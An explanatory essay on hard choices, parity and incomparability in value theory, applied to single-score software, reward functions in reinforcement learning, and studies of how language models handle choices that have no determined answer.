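Step 4 relies on a principle about equality: if two things are equally good, either can take the other's place in any comparison. The pie with cream tastes better than the plain pie. So if the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, the pie with cream would also taste better than the sorbet, which the diner denies. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or the principle about equality.

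The easiest premise to defend is that cream improves the pie. If one dollop makes too little difference to notice, we can add another and a pinch of cinnamon. The improvement must be in the respect that matters, since a dollar under the plate doesn't make the pie tastier. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner raised a related worry about careers, where Chang's improvement is an extra $1,000 of salary. The money might make a job in law better as a legal career without making it better as a career. Chang replies that we can instead compare a career in public interest law with one in corporate law, and add $1,000 to the public interest salary. It still doesn't follow that the better-paid public interest job is better than the corporate one.

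The premise that neither dessert tastes better relies on the diner's authority over her own tastes. Jeff McMahan objected that by the time we taste the second thing, our memory of the first is fading. Chang answers by replacing the desserts with two dresses, which someone can look at side by side. This avoids the memory problem, but the person may still be undecided. The premise has to be that neither is better, which is a stronger judgement than "I can't say that either is better".

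The most doubtful premise is that adding cream does not make the pie better than the sorbet. Someone comparing areas by eye might see that one circle is slightly larger than another, but not that either circle is larger or smaller than a certain triangle. Her impressions follow the same pattern as the diner's. But areas always obey trichotomy, and the circles differ in size, so at least one of them must be larger or smaller than the triangle even though she can't see it. The pattern therefore proves the premise only if there is no fact about which option is better that the person judging could miss. That is plausible for how a dessert tastes to someone right now, but much less obvious for merit.

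### Whether we simply cannot tell

*Epistemicists*, such as Donald Regan, hold that in a hard case one option is better or the two are equally good, even if we can't find out which. The example of the circles and the triangle shows how strong this position is. Similar things are easier to compare than dissimilar ones, so small improvements would often leave us undecided even if there were a precise truth. Epistemicists can also concede the dessert example. Chang acknowledges that a sceptic might admit that trichotomy fails for a person's own tastes but maintain it for careers, justice and appointments, where nobody has that kind of authority.

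Chang answers with the example of a hiring committee. A philosophy department wants to know which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more philosophical talent in her writing so far. The members study all the work, discuss it, collect opinions from around the world and scrutinise the references. They conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says the members are not uncertain, because their research has given them positive evidence that neither candidate is better, rather than merely failing to show that one is. If such judgements are common, an epistemicist has to say that careful people keep making the same mistake, and should explain why.

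If nobody can compare two very different records precisely, though, a careful committee will notice large differences in talent and miss small ones. It could easily conclude that neither candidate is more talented when it has only failed to find a difference.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that practical certainty, which is enough confidence given what is at stake, is all we need here, even if we lack knowledge. Someone on her way to work can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, but she would need far more confidence that she hadn't left a baby in a closed car. A committee could likewise be certain enough to act on its view that neither candidate is better. This is sensible advice for committees, but a judgement can be false even when a committee is confident enough to act on it.

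Chang also has a version of the argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. A legal career is better than a philosophical one if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. If a single dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one, then at some salary in between the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one, contrary to the assumption.

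An epistemicist has to reply that a single dollar does sometimes determine which career is better. Anyone who scores careers with exact weights has already accepted this odd-sounding claim, because at some salary one more dollar changes which career scores higher.

### Incomparable or on a par

If neither option is better and they are not equally good, trichotomy implies that they are incomparable, as Raz concludes. Chang argues that at least some such pairs are comparable.

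Chang's *chaining argument* starts from the assumption that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing from the one before by a small change in a single respect of creativity. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi because he is more creative. Chang argues that such a small change can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Mozart must therefore be comparable with the next sculptor in the line, and so on up to Michelangelo. If Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo but is not better, worse or equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.

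She limits this principle to cases in which one respect can be traded off against another. Many economists since the 1930s have held that nobody can compare different people's well-being. On their view, one state of society is better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people are at levels 10 and 9 in one state, and at 9 and 10 in another, the states are therefore incomparable. But if the first person's level in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better, so a small change has made the two states comparable.

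The chain also resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is plainly not one. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with", and that Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. This objection is serious, because a defender of incomparability can say that Mozart is comparable with terrible sculptors and incomparable with great ones, and that the boundary is blurred, as it is with heaps.

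Chang's other argument concerns choice. People choose between careers as rational agents, and sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one. She thinks this would be impossible if the careers were incomparable. It is rational to choose the better of two options, or either one if they are equally good. But if they are incomparable, on her view, there is no rational basis for choosing between them, so the choice is not an exercise of reason.

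Raz disagrees. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable and someone wants the pear. Raz holds that this desire makes choosing the pear rational, even though it doesn't count in comparing the two fruits. Chang replies that if the desire is relevant to the choice, it should have counted in the comparison from the beginning, and the pear may then be better. If it isn't relevant, Chang argues, bringing it in later changes the question.

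But Chang also notes a simpler reading of Raz, on which a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no overall reason against it. She objects that "not worse" can justify a choice only when it is the result of a successful comparison. Raz's condition seems reasonable enough, however, and someone who takes the pear on those grounds doesn't seem irrational. Chang's argument from choice is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already agreed with Raz.

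In *Hard Choices*, Chang explains the fourth relation by describing differences in value. The difference in tastiness between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. The difference between the sorbet and the pie isn't zero, but it favours neither. Two things related in this way are *on a par*.

| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
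|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes, A | Yes |
| Worse | Yes, B | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

Chang thinks a difference that has a size but no direction sounds strange because we assume that values work like lengths and weights, whereas values also have qualities. Two things are on a par, she says, if they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. For example, two student essays might both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed, the other well written but only repeating what the class covered. She admits that the boundaries of a neighbourhood are open to dispute. One of the two B essays might still be better than the other, in which case the neighbourhood was too large.

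Unlike equality, parity never holds between a thing and itself, and two things that are each on a par with a third need not be on a par with each other. The pie with cream and the plain pie are both on a par with the sorbet, yet the pie with cream is better than the plain one.

This affects a rule that looks harmless, that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. Hedden points out that the rule leads to cycles if parity exists. Suppose three friends all share the diner's tastes, and a host can serve one of three menus:

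| | Xu | Yan | Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu 1 | Pie with cream | Sorbet | Plain pie |
| Menu 2 | Plain pie | Pie with cream | Sorbet |
| Menu 3 | Sorbet | Plain pie | Pie with cream |

Menu 1 is better than menu 2 because it is better for Xu and not worse for Yan or Zoe, whose desserts are on a par. Likewise, menu 2 is better than menu 3 because of Yan, and menu 3 is better than menu 1 because of Zoe, so the ranking is circular. The same could happen with three criteria on an assessment form in place of the three friends. If parity exists, then before calling one applicant better than another, an assessor must check that the applicant is at least as good on every criterion, not merely that the applicant isn't worse on any.

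### Vagueness

John Broome instead explains hard cases by saying that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. On his view, it is neither true nor false that one option is better in such a case.

To apply Broome's argument to the two careers, suppose there is a band of salaries at which the legal career is definitely not better than the philosophical one, not worse and not equally good. The band surely doesn't end at an exact dollar, so at its upper edge there should be salaries for which it is false that philosophy is better, but not quite false that law is better. Broome thinks that whenever this is so, law is better. Those salaries therefore lie above the band, and the band has no blurred edge. Since "better than" plainly is vague, Broome concludes that no such band exists, and that everything between "worse" and "better" is a matter of vagueness.

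Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample to the step in which Broome infers that law is better. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The bronze without the crown is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it isn't determinately false that the statue is heavier than that bronze. By Broome's reasoning, the statue is therefore heavier, so at least some of the crown must already be part of the statue. By the same reasoning, the bronze with the crown is heavier than the statue, so some of the crown is not yet part of the statue. But nobody thinks that only some of the crown has joined the statue. Other philosophers have tried to repair Broome's principle, with disputed results.

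Chang argues that hard comparisons are not cases of vagueness, because people resolve the two differently. Suppose Jack has to sort Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, into a "bald" or "not bald" pile, and nothing depends on the result. He might as well toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack and Jill have to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, they shouldn't decide by tossing a coin, and if they give different answers, they can argue about it.

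A defender of vagueness can press the point with weights. Mozart comes out ahead on one weighting of the various respects of creativity, and Michelangelo on another, much as Herbert is bald on one exact definition of "bald" and not on another. Perhaps the weightings are simply exact definitions of "more creative". Chang replies that the disagreement reappears at the level of the weights. Whether originality matters more to philosophical talent than clarity does is a real question, and a coin can't answer it. (She uses "weighting" as a loose metaphor for whatever connects the respects with the overall verdict, not only for a formula that adds them up.)

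She seems right that people really disagree about weights, but this supports parity less than it seems to. She concedes that there might be another kind of vagueness, in which borderline cases are open to argument, although nobody has yet explained it to her satisfaction. The disagreement also fits epistemicism at least as well as it fits parity, since on the epistemicist view Jack and Jill are arguing about a fact. If Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, anyone who says that Mozart is more creative is mistaken.

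### What ordinary comparisons seem to imply

Dorr and colleagues argue for trichotomy from the way people use comparative words. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we infer that Kyle's is better. On Chang's view this inference can fail, because the papers may be on a par, yet hardly anyone notices a problem with it.

Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity. Applied to hiring, it implies that a good hire is better than one who isn't good. Suppose Ana just counts as a good hire with a teamwork score of 4 but wouldn't with 3.8, and that Ben is on a par with her at either score. If Ben is a good hire, he is better than Ana with 3.8. If he isn't, Ana with 4 is better than him. Either way, he can't be on a par with her at both scores.

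A believer in parity could reply that hard cases never straddle the line between good and not good. But the same reasoning applies to the lines for "very good", "extremely good" and so on, so hard cases would all have to fit into the narrow gaps between these lines. Nothing about Ana and Ben suggests that their case does.

The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Suppose the firm accepts any weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6, and calls applicants good only if they total at least 6 under all of those weights. Ana's total runs from 6.0 to 7.0, so she is good. Fay scores 3 for productivity and 9.5 for teamwork, which gives her 6.9 at a weight of 0.4 but only 5.6 at 0.6, so she isn't good. But at 0.4 Fay beats Ana by 6.9 to 6.0, so Ana isn't better under every weight the firm accepts. This shows how the principle could be false, but not why it seems so obvious, which Dorr and colleagues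 think their opponents have to explain. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from this principle and maintains that some things are incomparable in value.

Dorr and colleagues think apparent failures of trichotomy are borderline cases. Unlike Broome, they accept that every statement is either true or not, even when it is vague. They hold that Ana is better than Ben, worse than him, or equally good, although it may be vague which.

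### More than one permissible preference

Hájek and Rabinowicz model the value of options using permissible preference orderings. According to Dorr and colleagues, Rabinowicz had earlier proposed that one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and that two things are equally good if we are required to be indifferent between them. If one person is permitted to prefer the pie and another the sorbet, neither dessert is better and they are not equally good.

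This approach explains the small improvement argument. Suppose the permissible weights on productivity run from 0.45 to 0.55. Ana beats Ben at the upper end and loses to him at the lower end, so neither is better. If Ana's teamwork score rises from 4 to 4.2, the improved Ana beats the original under every permissible weight, but Ben still beats the improved Ana at 0.45, by 6.65 to 6.36. All three premises of the argument are therefore true, without any ignorance or vagueness.

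The two totals have to be compared at each weight. The original Ana's total runs from 6.25 to 6.75 and the improved Ana's from 6.36 to 6.84. Because these ranges overlap, someone who looked only at them might conclude, absurdly, that neither version is better. Chang argues more generally, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

Hájek and Rabinowicz add degrees, so that one thing can come closer than another to being better. We might say that an applicant who wins under nearly all the permissible weights is nearly better than her rival, while Ana and Ben are about as far as a pair can be from either being better than the other.

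Dorr and colleagues object to Rabinowicz's definitions. In his account, one thing is at least as good as another if we must either prefer it or be indifferent. Suppose the permissible weights run from 0.5 to 0.6, and Ana ties with Ben at 0.5 but scores higher at every other permissible weight. She is then at least as good as he is, and he is not at least as good as she is. Strangely, she still doesn't count as better, because one permissible weight yields indifference. We could avoid this by calling an option better when it never scores lower and sometimes scores higher, but then being better would no longer mean that everyone is required to prefer it.

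### What each view implies about weights

Many people come to doubt trichotomy by thinking about weights. If Ana is better than Ben, or exactly as good, one way of weighing productivity against teamwork should explain why, but nothing seems to favour one way over all the others. The table shows what each view implies for the weights, assuming the criteria can be added together.

| View | What is true of Ana and Ben in a hard case | What follows for the weights |
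|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One is better or they are equally good, but nobody can tell which | One correct set, which is unknown |
| Vagueness | They are a borderline case of "better" | A vague set: some weights are clearly wrong, and no definite fact selects one of the rest |
| Incomparability | No positive relation holds between them | No correct set for this pair, not even one that produces a tie |
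| Permissible preferences | It is permissible to prefer either | Several permissible sets, none of them more correct than the others |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good | Several eligible sets, none of which settles the comparison, and the choice among them is not arbitrary |

If the case really is hard, the manager could not know on any of these views that 0.55 is the correct weight. An epistemicist thinks that a correct weight exists, but if the manager knew it, she would know whether Ana was better. On the other views, there is no single correct weight.

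What she could do next depends on which view is true. If epistemicism is true, it makes sense to keep looking for the right weight, although some epistemicists think it may be impossible to find. If hard cases are vague in the ordinary way, she can stipulate 0.55 without making a mistake, as long as she doesn't present it as a discovery. If more than one preference is permissible, another firm that chose 0.45 would be just as reasonable.

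Even if no set of weights is correct, some can be ruled out. A defender of incomparability who agrees that Ana is better than Eve has already rejected weights of one ninth or less. The remaining weights can still rank the easy pairs correctly, and only the totals for pairs like Ana and Ben would be meaningless.

Parity is the hardest of the views to translate. If Ana and Ben are on a par, it is false that Ana is better, no matter which eligible weights produced her 6.75. Chang holds that it is still an open question which weighting to adopt, if any. In her later work, she argues that people can settle such choices by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason.

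## Whether a single score can register a hard case

The firm's software gives each applicant one total and compares the totals. Suppose the manager weights productivity and teamwork equally. Ana scores 9 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, and Ben scores 5 and 8, so they tie at 6.5. If Ana's productivity score rises to 9.2, she wins by 6.6 to 6.5. But if the choice between them is a hard case, such a small improvement shouldn't settle it.

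Other weights or a cleverer formula would not help. Let S be any function that gives each option a real number, and let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. In a hard case, A+ is better than A, but neither A nor A+ is better or worse than B. A score that shows one option ahead only when it really is better would therefore need

S(A+) > S(A), S(A) = S(B) and S(A+) = S(B)

The two equations give A and A+ the same score, which the inequality rules out. The proof uses only the fact that S produces a single number, so it holds whether S is a plain weighted sum, a sum with interaction terms or a large neural network.

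An engineer might add a margin, so that totals less than 0.3 apart count as too close to call. This correctly makes the improved Ana too close to Ben to call, but it also makes her too close to the original Ana, whom she plainly beats. The software could fix this by first checking whether one applicant is at least as good on both criteria and better on one, and applying the margin only if neither is. This works for Ana and Ben, but only because the software uses their separate scores. The proof concerns what a single total can show, so it may not apply to a machine that keeps more than the total.

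Epistemicists can accept the proof without worrying, because they think a correct total would put Ana and Ben in the right order. The total's only fault would be that it doesn't measure how unsure the manager should be.

### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a much broader conclusion. His argument has three premises:

1. Machine learning needs an objective function, which expresses how well a system is doing as a single number.
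2. One number can only be greater than another, smaller or equal, so such a function presupposes trichotomy.
3. Some human choices violate trichotomy, because the options are on a par.

Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve some choices, however capable it becomes. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has described the company's goal as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". Goodman replies that hard choices would remain if Chang is right about parity.

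The third premise is as controversial as parity, but the argument doesn't depend on parity. It would work just as well if some options were incomparable, or if reasonable people could prefer either of two options.

The problem lies between the first premise and the second, because an objective function often grades the system rather than the options. Suppose experienced managers look at a thousand pairs of past applicants and label each pair "first better", "second better", "equally good" or "hard". An engineer then trains a network to predict the labels, using an objective function that adds up its mistakes. This function ranks versions of the network, and trichotomy holds for their numbers of mistakes, but the network can still label Ana and Ben "hard".

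Goodman partly allows for this, since he equates the objective function with a utility function only where the system is meant to optimise someone's utility, for example by recommending the best option. His limit therefore applies to the many systems that choose by maximising a score, but not to all machine learning. He could add that labelling a case as hard does not resolve it. He thinks people resolve hard choices by committing themselves, for instance to one definition of fairness, and that machines should not do this for them.

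His argument also raises a problem for attempts to learn what people value from what they choose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should start out uncertain about human values and learn them from people's choices. Suppose Alice chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet on taste alone. The standard theory implies that she finds the pie at least as tasty. If she also prefers pie with cream to plain pie, the theory predicts that she will tend to choose pie with cream over sorbet. But if the pie and the sorbet are on a par, neither conclusion reliably follows.

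Goodman supports this with evidence that people often form their preferences while choosing. Psychologists have found that people's answers differ systematically depending on whether they choose between things or put prices on them. This finding fits the idea that a preference can be undetermined until someone chooses, but it fits equally well with the idea that one option is better and people are bad at judging which.

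### When one reward is enough

Reinforcement learning relies on a bold assumption, the reward hypothesis, which Goodman also rejects. The computer scientist Richard Sutton states it as the claim that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when this is true.

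They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, where a history is a sequence of things an agent observes and does, and among gambles that lead to different histories. Given this interpretation, they prove that one reward function can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
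| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
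| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step |

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility for each complete history. The fifth makes it possible to build that utility from rewards that depend only on the latest step:

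u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here t is a step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and u is the utility.

Hard cases may violate the completeness axiom. Bowling and colleagues note that being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana differs from having no preference, and they cite Chang on comparing justice with mercy. If the manager neither prefers one applicant nor is indifferent between them, no reward function can represent her preferences.

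A designer could preserve completeness by recording every hard case as indifference, but this would conflict with transitivity. If both versions of Ana count as equal to Ben, transitivity makes them equal to each other, as in the proof above.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. They are right about incomparability, but incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, is not by itself an obstacle, because the theorem they rely on constructs a scale from the agent's preferences.

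*The Specification Trap* (2025) starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality share no common measure, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. The conclusion follows only if some options also can't be ranked, and hard cases are the main evidence that some can't.

A goal may also lack a single reward for reasons unrelated to hard cases. Suppose a taxi must be as fast as possible while keeping its average risk at 2 or below. Route A, with a speed of 5 and a risk of 1, is better than route B, which has a speed of 9 but a risk of 3, over the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides between one of these routes and a very safe one with a speed of 1 and no risk. Tossing between A and the safe route gives an average speed of 3 and an average risk of 0.5, while tossing between B and the safe route gives 5 and 1.5. The toss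 with B is now better because it is faster and within the limit. This reversal violates independence, even though every comparison had a clear answer. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

On the other hand, it can be trivially easy to write a reward for a system that only has to act in a certain way. If the goal specifies one action per situation, the system can get +1 for taking that action and −1 for doing anything else, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains. For Ana and Ben, the desired action could be to send both files to the manager, marked "hard". This reward ranks the software's possible actions without ranking the applicants.

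### What optimisers leave out

Wang thinks Goodman and Chang say too little about how actual systems choose, and he starts with that question. He calls hard cases "incommensurable". His *Identification Problem* is that AI agents designed as optimisers can't tell these cases apart from ties and clear preferences. An agent that maximises a weighted sum can't do this because, as already noted, a single total presupposes completeness.

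Some systems keep a list of all the Pareto-optimal options instead. Suppose only Ana and Eve apply, and Ana scores 9 and 4 while Eve scores 1 and 5, with the second score for teamwork. Such a system keeps both because Eve is slightly better at teamwork, even though everyone agrees that Ana would be the better hire. Wang's own example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which are both Pareto-optimal if cake has any value.

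Pareto methods can't separate hard cases from ties either. A shopper might be indifferent between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and one of 1 apple and 7 oranges, or might find the choice hard. Both bundles are Pareto-optimal either way. Wang accepts that these methods are meant to discard bad options, not to make the final choice, but he objects that no later step in the usual process separates hard cases from ties. A designer could add such a step, and Wang sketches one that uses several slightly different sets of weights.

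Wang describes three problems that result. One, which he calls the blockage problem, arises even when everyone agrees and is certain. Suppose all the experts on fair hiring are sure that productivity and teamwork both matter, that no exact exchange rate between them is correct, and that the choice between Ana and Ben is hard. A weighted sum will still put one candidate ahead, so it can't be aligned with the experts' unanimous view. Pure utilitarians avoid the problem, as do followers of John Rawls who put their principles in a strict order of priority, but most people's values aren't structured so simply.

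The untrustworthiness problem is that people may distrust a machine that makes hard choices without difficulty. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang says that if the student had found this easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and that we may feel a similar suspicion about machines. This seems the weakest of the three problems, because a trajectory planner's total doesn't reveal a lack of care in the way the student's easy choice might. People would have a better reason for distrust if the software presented 6.75 against 6.35 as proof that Ana is the better applicant.

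The unreliability problem concerns systems that learn from choices. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may have preferred Lisbon, she may have found the choice hard and picked arbitrarily, or she may have found it hard at first and then formed a preference by thinking it over. The record of her choice is the same in each case. If the manager tosses a coin and hires Ben, software that assumes she preferred him will infer that her weight on productivity is no higher than 0.5.

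Repeated choices reveal more than this, though. Suppose the manager always picks the improved Ana over the original, but splits evenly between the original Ana and Ben, and also between the improved Ana and Ben. As Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, explain, models that add independent random noise to one score per option obey a rule called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates:

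P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)]

The manager picks the improved Ana over the original every time, and the original over Ben half the time. She should therefore pick the improved Ana over Ben every time, but she does so only half the time, so no single score with this sort of noise can explain her choices. Her choices still don't show that the case is hard, because she could make the same ones if one applicant were better and she couldn't see which.

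### Systems that have to act

A self-driving car has to follow some path at every moment, whether or not the choice is hard. Wang himself points out that people have long let ordinary software choose for them without asking it to identify hard cases, and seem happy with the results. He thinks it would be a double standard to fault AI for being unable to identify them. But he thinks the problem matters more now because AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised. He also warns that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and dangerous.

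If Ana and Ben are on a par, software that picks Ana has not picked the worse applicant. Identifying a hard case is therefore most useful when there is another way to handle it, such as holding another interview, asking a manager or drawing lots. A firm usually has time for such steps, unlike a self-driving car in traffic.

But fixed weights also have an effect that appears only over many choices. With a weight of 0.55 on productivity, the software decides every case like Ana and Ben's in favour of the person like Ana. After a few hundred such hires, the firm would be full of productive people who are poor at teamwork, although no manager judged any of them better than the candidates they beat. A similar pattern builds up when a car's planner always leaves cyclists slightly less room, and the car's designers can look for it in tests.

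### Uncertainty in the output

Many systems produce probabilities as well as a choice, so perhaps an even split could indicate a hard case. *Entropy* is a common measure of how evenly a system spreads its probabilities. With two options, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits.

Wang objects that ties and ordinary uncertainty also produce high entropy. Software might give two applicants 50 per cent each because they are identical, because half of one file is missing, or because the choice is hard.

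A designer could distinguish some of these cases by changing the input. If slightly improving one applicant's record moves nearly all the probability to her, the two were probably tied. If adding the missing pages moves nearly all of it to either applicant, the software lacked information. If neither change makes much difference, the case may well be hard, although an epistemicist will say that the relevant information is just more difficult to get. This test requires several queries, and a single entropy figure can't replace them.

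Researchers often treat an even split between two options as indifference without testing whether it is. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines language models that sometimes pick whichever option comes first. It averages their answers over both orders, which turns these cases into 50–50 splits, and treats them as indifference. Its utility model then predicted the language models' other choices better. This is a reasonable way to improve predictions, but a language model might also pick the first option because the choice is hard. Slightly improving the second option would test this, since a model that was indifferent should then prefer it.

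Chawla and colleagues looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity in seven fairly small language models. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for noise around a single score to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

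The researchers could often predict a model's choices better by assuming that it switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. This closely resembles the permissible orderings of Hájek and Rabinowicz, but it doesn't show that the models were registering hard cases, because the violations also occurred with cities and isotopes, where one answer is correct. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about half-lives took the equivalent of about four rankings, while predicting Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car took only one. The number of rankings is evidently a poor guide to whether a choice is hard. Asking a model only once also gives an answer from just one of its rankings, with no sign that the others exist.

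### Language models that call a choice hard

A modern language model, if told about Sartre's student, will probably reply that the choice is hard and sensibly explain why. Wang acknowledges this but doesn't think it solves the Identification Problem. He thinks a language model predicts text and plays the part of someone deciding, without weighing any objectives of its own. He allows that a model could in theory learn to label the choices people find hard, but he thinks there is too little suitable data in practice, because choices rarely reveal hardness and most people have never learned to distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty. A small group of philosophers could label the examples, but they would poorly represent everyone else.

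The firm may not care whether the model really deliberates, as long as it labels hard cases accurately. To do that, the model would have to keep the label when either applicant improves slightly, remove it when either improves a lot, and not apply it to ties or to cases where a file is missing. A fluent paragraph about how difficult the decision is doesn't show that a model can do this.

The limited evidence suggests that language models are too decisive. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of dilemmas about allocating kidneys, people expressed indecision in most scenarios, while the models did so in very few. One Claude model was indecisive more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. Indecision is only a rough sign of a hard case, because someone may also refuse to choose when they are reluctant to decide a stranger's fate.

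*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' and people's judgements of 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models' judgements were close to people's when people largely agreed, and much less close when they didn't. Most hard cases are probably among the dilemmas that divided people, although disagreement alone doesn't make a case hard, since one side may simply be wrong.

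Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested a more basic skill: noticing that no answer follows from the information given. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, then dates. This ranking doesn't tell us whether she would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry. On almost every such comparison, all four models favoured the bundle with the single best item, here the apple and the date. They did so even when the other bundle contained twenty items and the favoured one only one. The models seldom mentioned that this was an assumption, and giving them credit when they did barely changed the overall results.

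The person in this example may have a definite preference that she hasn't told anyone, so the case isn't necessarily hard. But a model that makes up an answer here seems unlikely to identify a hard case when given all the facts.

When given a partial list of someone's preferences and asked whether she preferred one item to another, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave definite answers that didn't follow from the list. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to make the opposite error, stopping their search too early and declaring the items incomparable even when a chain of stated preferences connected them. This partly explains why they did well on the questions that the list couldn't settle.

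Offering "not enough information" as an option helped Gemini on these questions, but led Claude to choose it when there was an answer. Letting the models write and run code made them almost perfect at ordinary preference questions, however long the lists. But they were wrong every time on the bundles with no determined answer, because they had written the rule about the best item into the program.

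## Scoring with a range of weights and referring hard cases to people

A single total cannot show that a case is hard, but software can calculate several totals using different weights. The firm first decides which weights a reasonable judge could adopt, called the *permissible weights*. The software scores every applicant under all of them and declares one applicant better than another only if she scores higher every time. If she scores higher under some permissible weights and her rival scores higher under others, the software reports a hard case.

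Suppose the firm accepts any weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on teamwork. Each applicant's total changes linearly with the weight, so anyone who leads at both ends of this range also leads everywhere in between, and the software only has to check the two ends. Ben scores 5 for productivity and 8 for teamwork, and the table compares him with three versions of Ana.

| Ana's scores | Ana and Ben at 0.4 | Ana and Ben at 0.6 | Verdict |
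|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 4 | 6.0 and 6.8 | 7.0 and 6.2 | Hard case |
| 9.2 and 4 | 6.08 and 6.8 | 7.12 and 6.2 | Hard case |
| 9 and 6 | 7.2 and 6.8 | 7.8 and 6.2 | Ana is better |

If Ana's productivity score rises to 9.2, the software ranks her above the original Ana, because her total is higher at both ends of the range of weights, but it still can't rank her against Ben. Raising her teamwork score from 4 to 6 is enough to rank her above him.

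The range also ranks Ana above Eve, whereas a Pareto method keeps both on the list because it in effect permits every weight between 0 and 1. At weights between 0.4 and 0.6, Ana beats Eve by at least 2.6 points.

Laitinen and Sahlgren expected parity to be much harder for machines to handle than the rival views. Two applicants who are each on a par with Ben need not be on a par with each other, so they thought training data would have to record parity for each pair, making the data hugely complex. But the table produces this pattern from two scores per applicant. Somebody still has to supply the range of weights, and might need many judgements about pairs to do so.

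As a side effect, applicants with different scores can never tie, because two totals that match at weights of both 0.4 and 0.6 must come from identical scores on both criteria. If a manager thinks two quite different applicants are exactly equally good, the software can't produce that result.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists reached a similar idea by dropping the completeness axiom. Robert Aumann did so in 1962, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences among gambles, provided that the preferences meet the other standard conditions. If U is the set, then

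A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

For the firm, U contains one weighted sum for each weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows Aumann in assuming that an expert who compares two courses of action has several utilities, one for each objective. It notes that practical methods of learning from people's preferences discard incomparable pairs. If so, they lose the best evidence of where the hard cases are before learning begins. Keeping the pairs is also difficult, because finding the smallest number of utilities that fits a set of incomplete preferences is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

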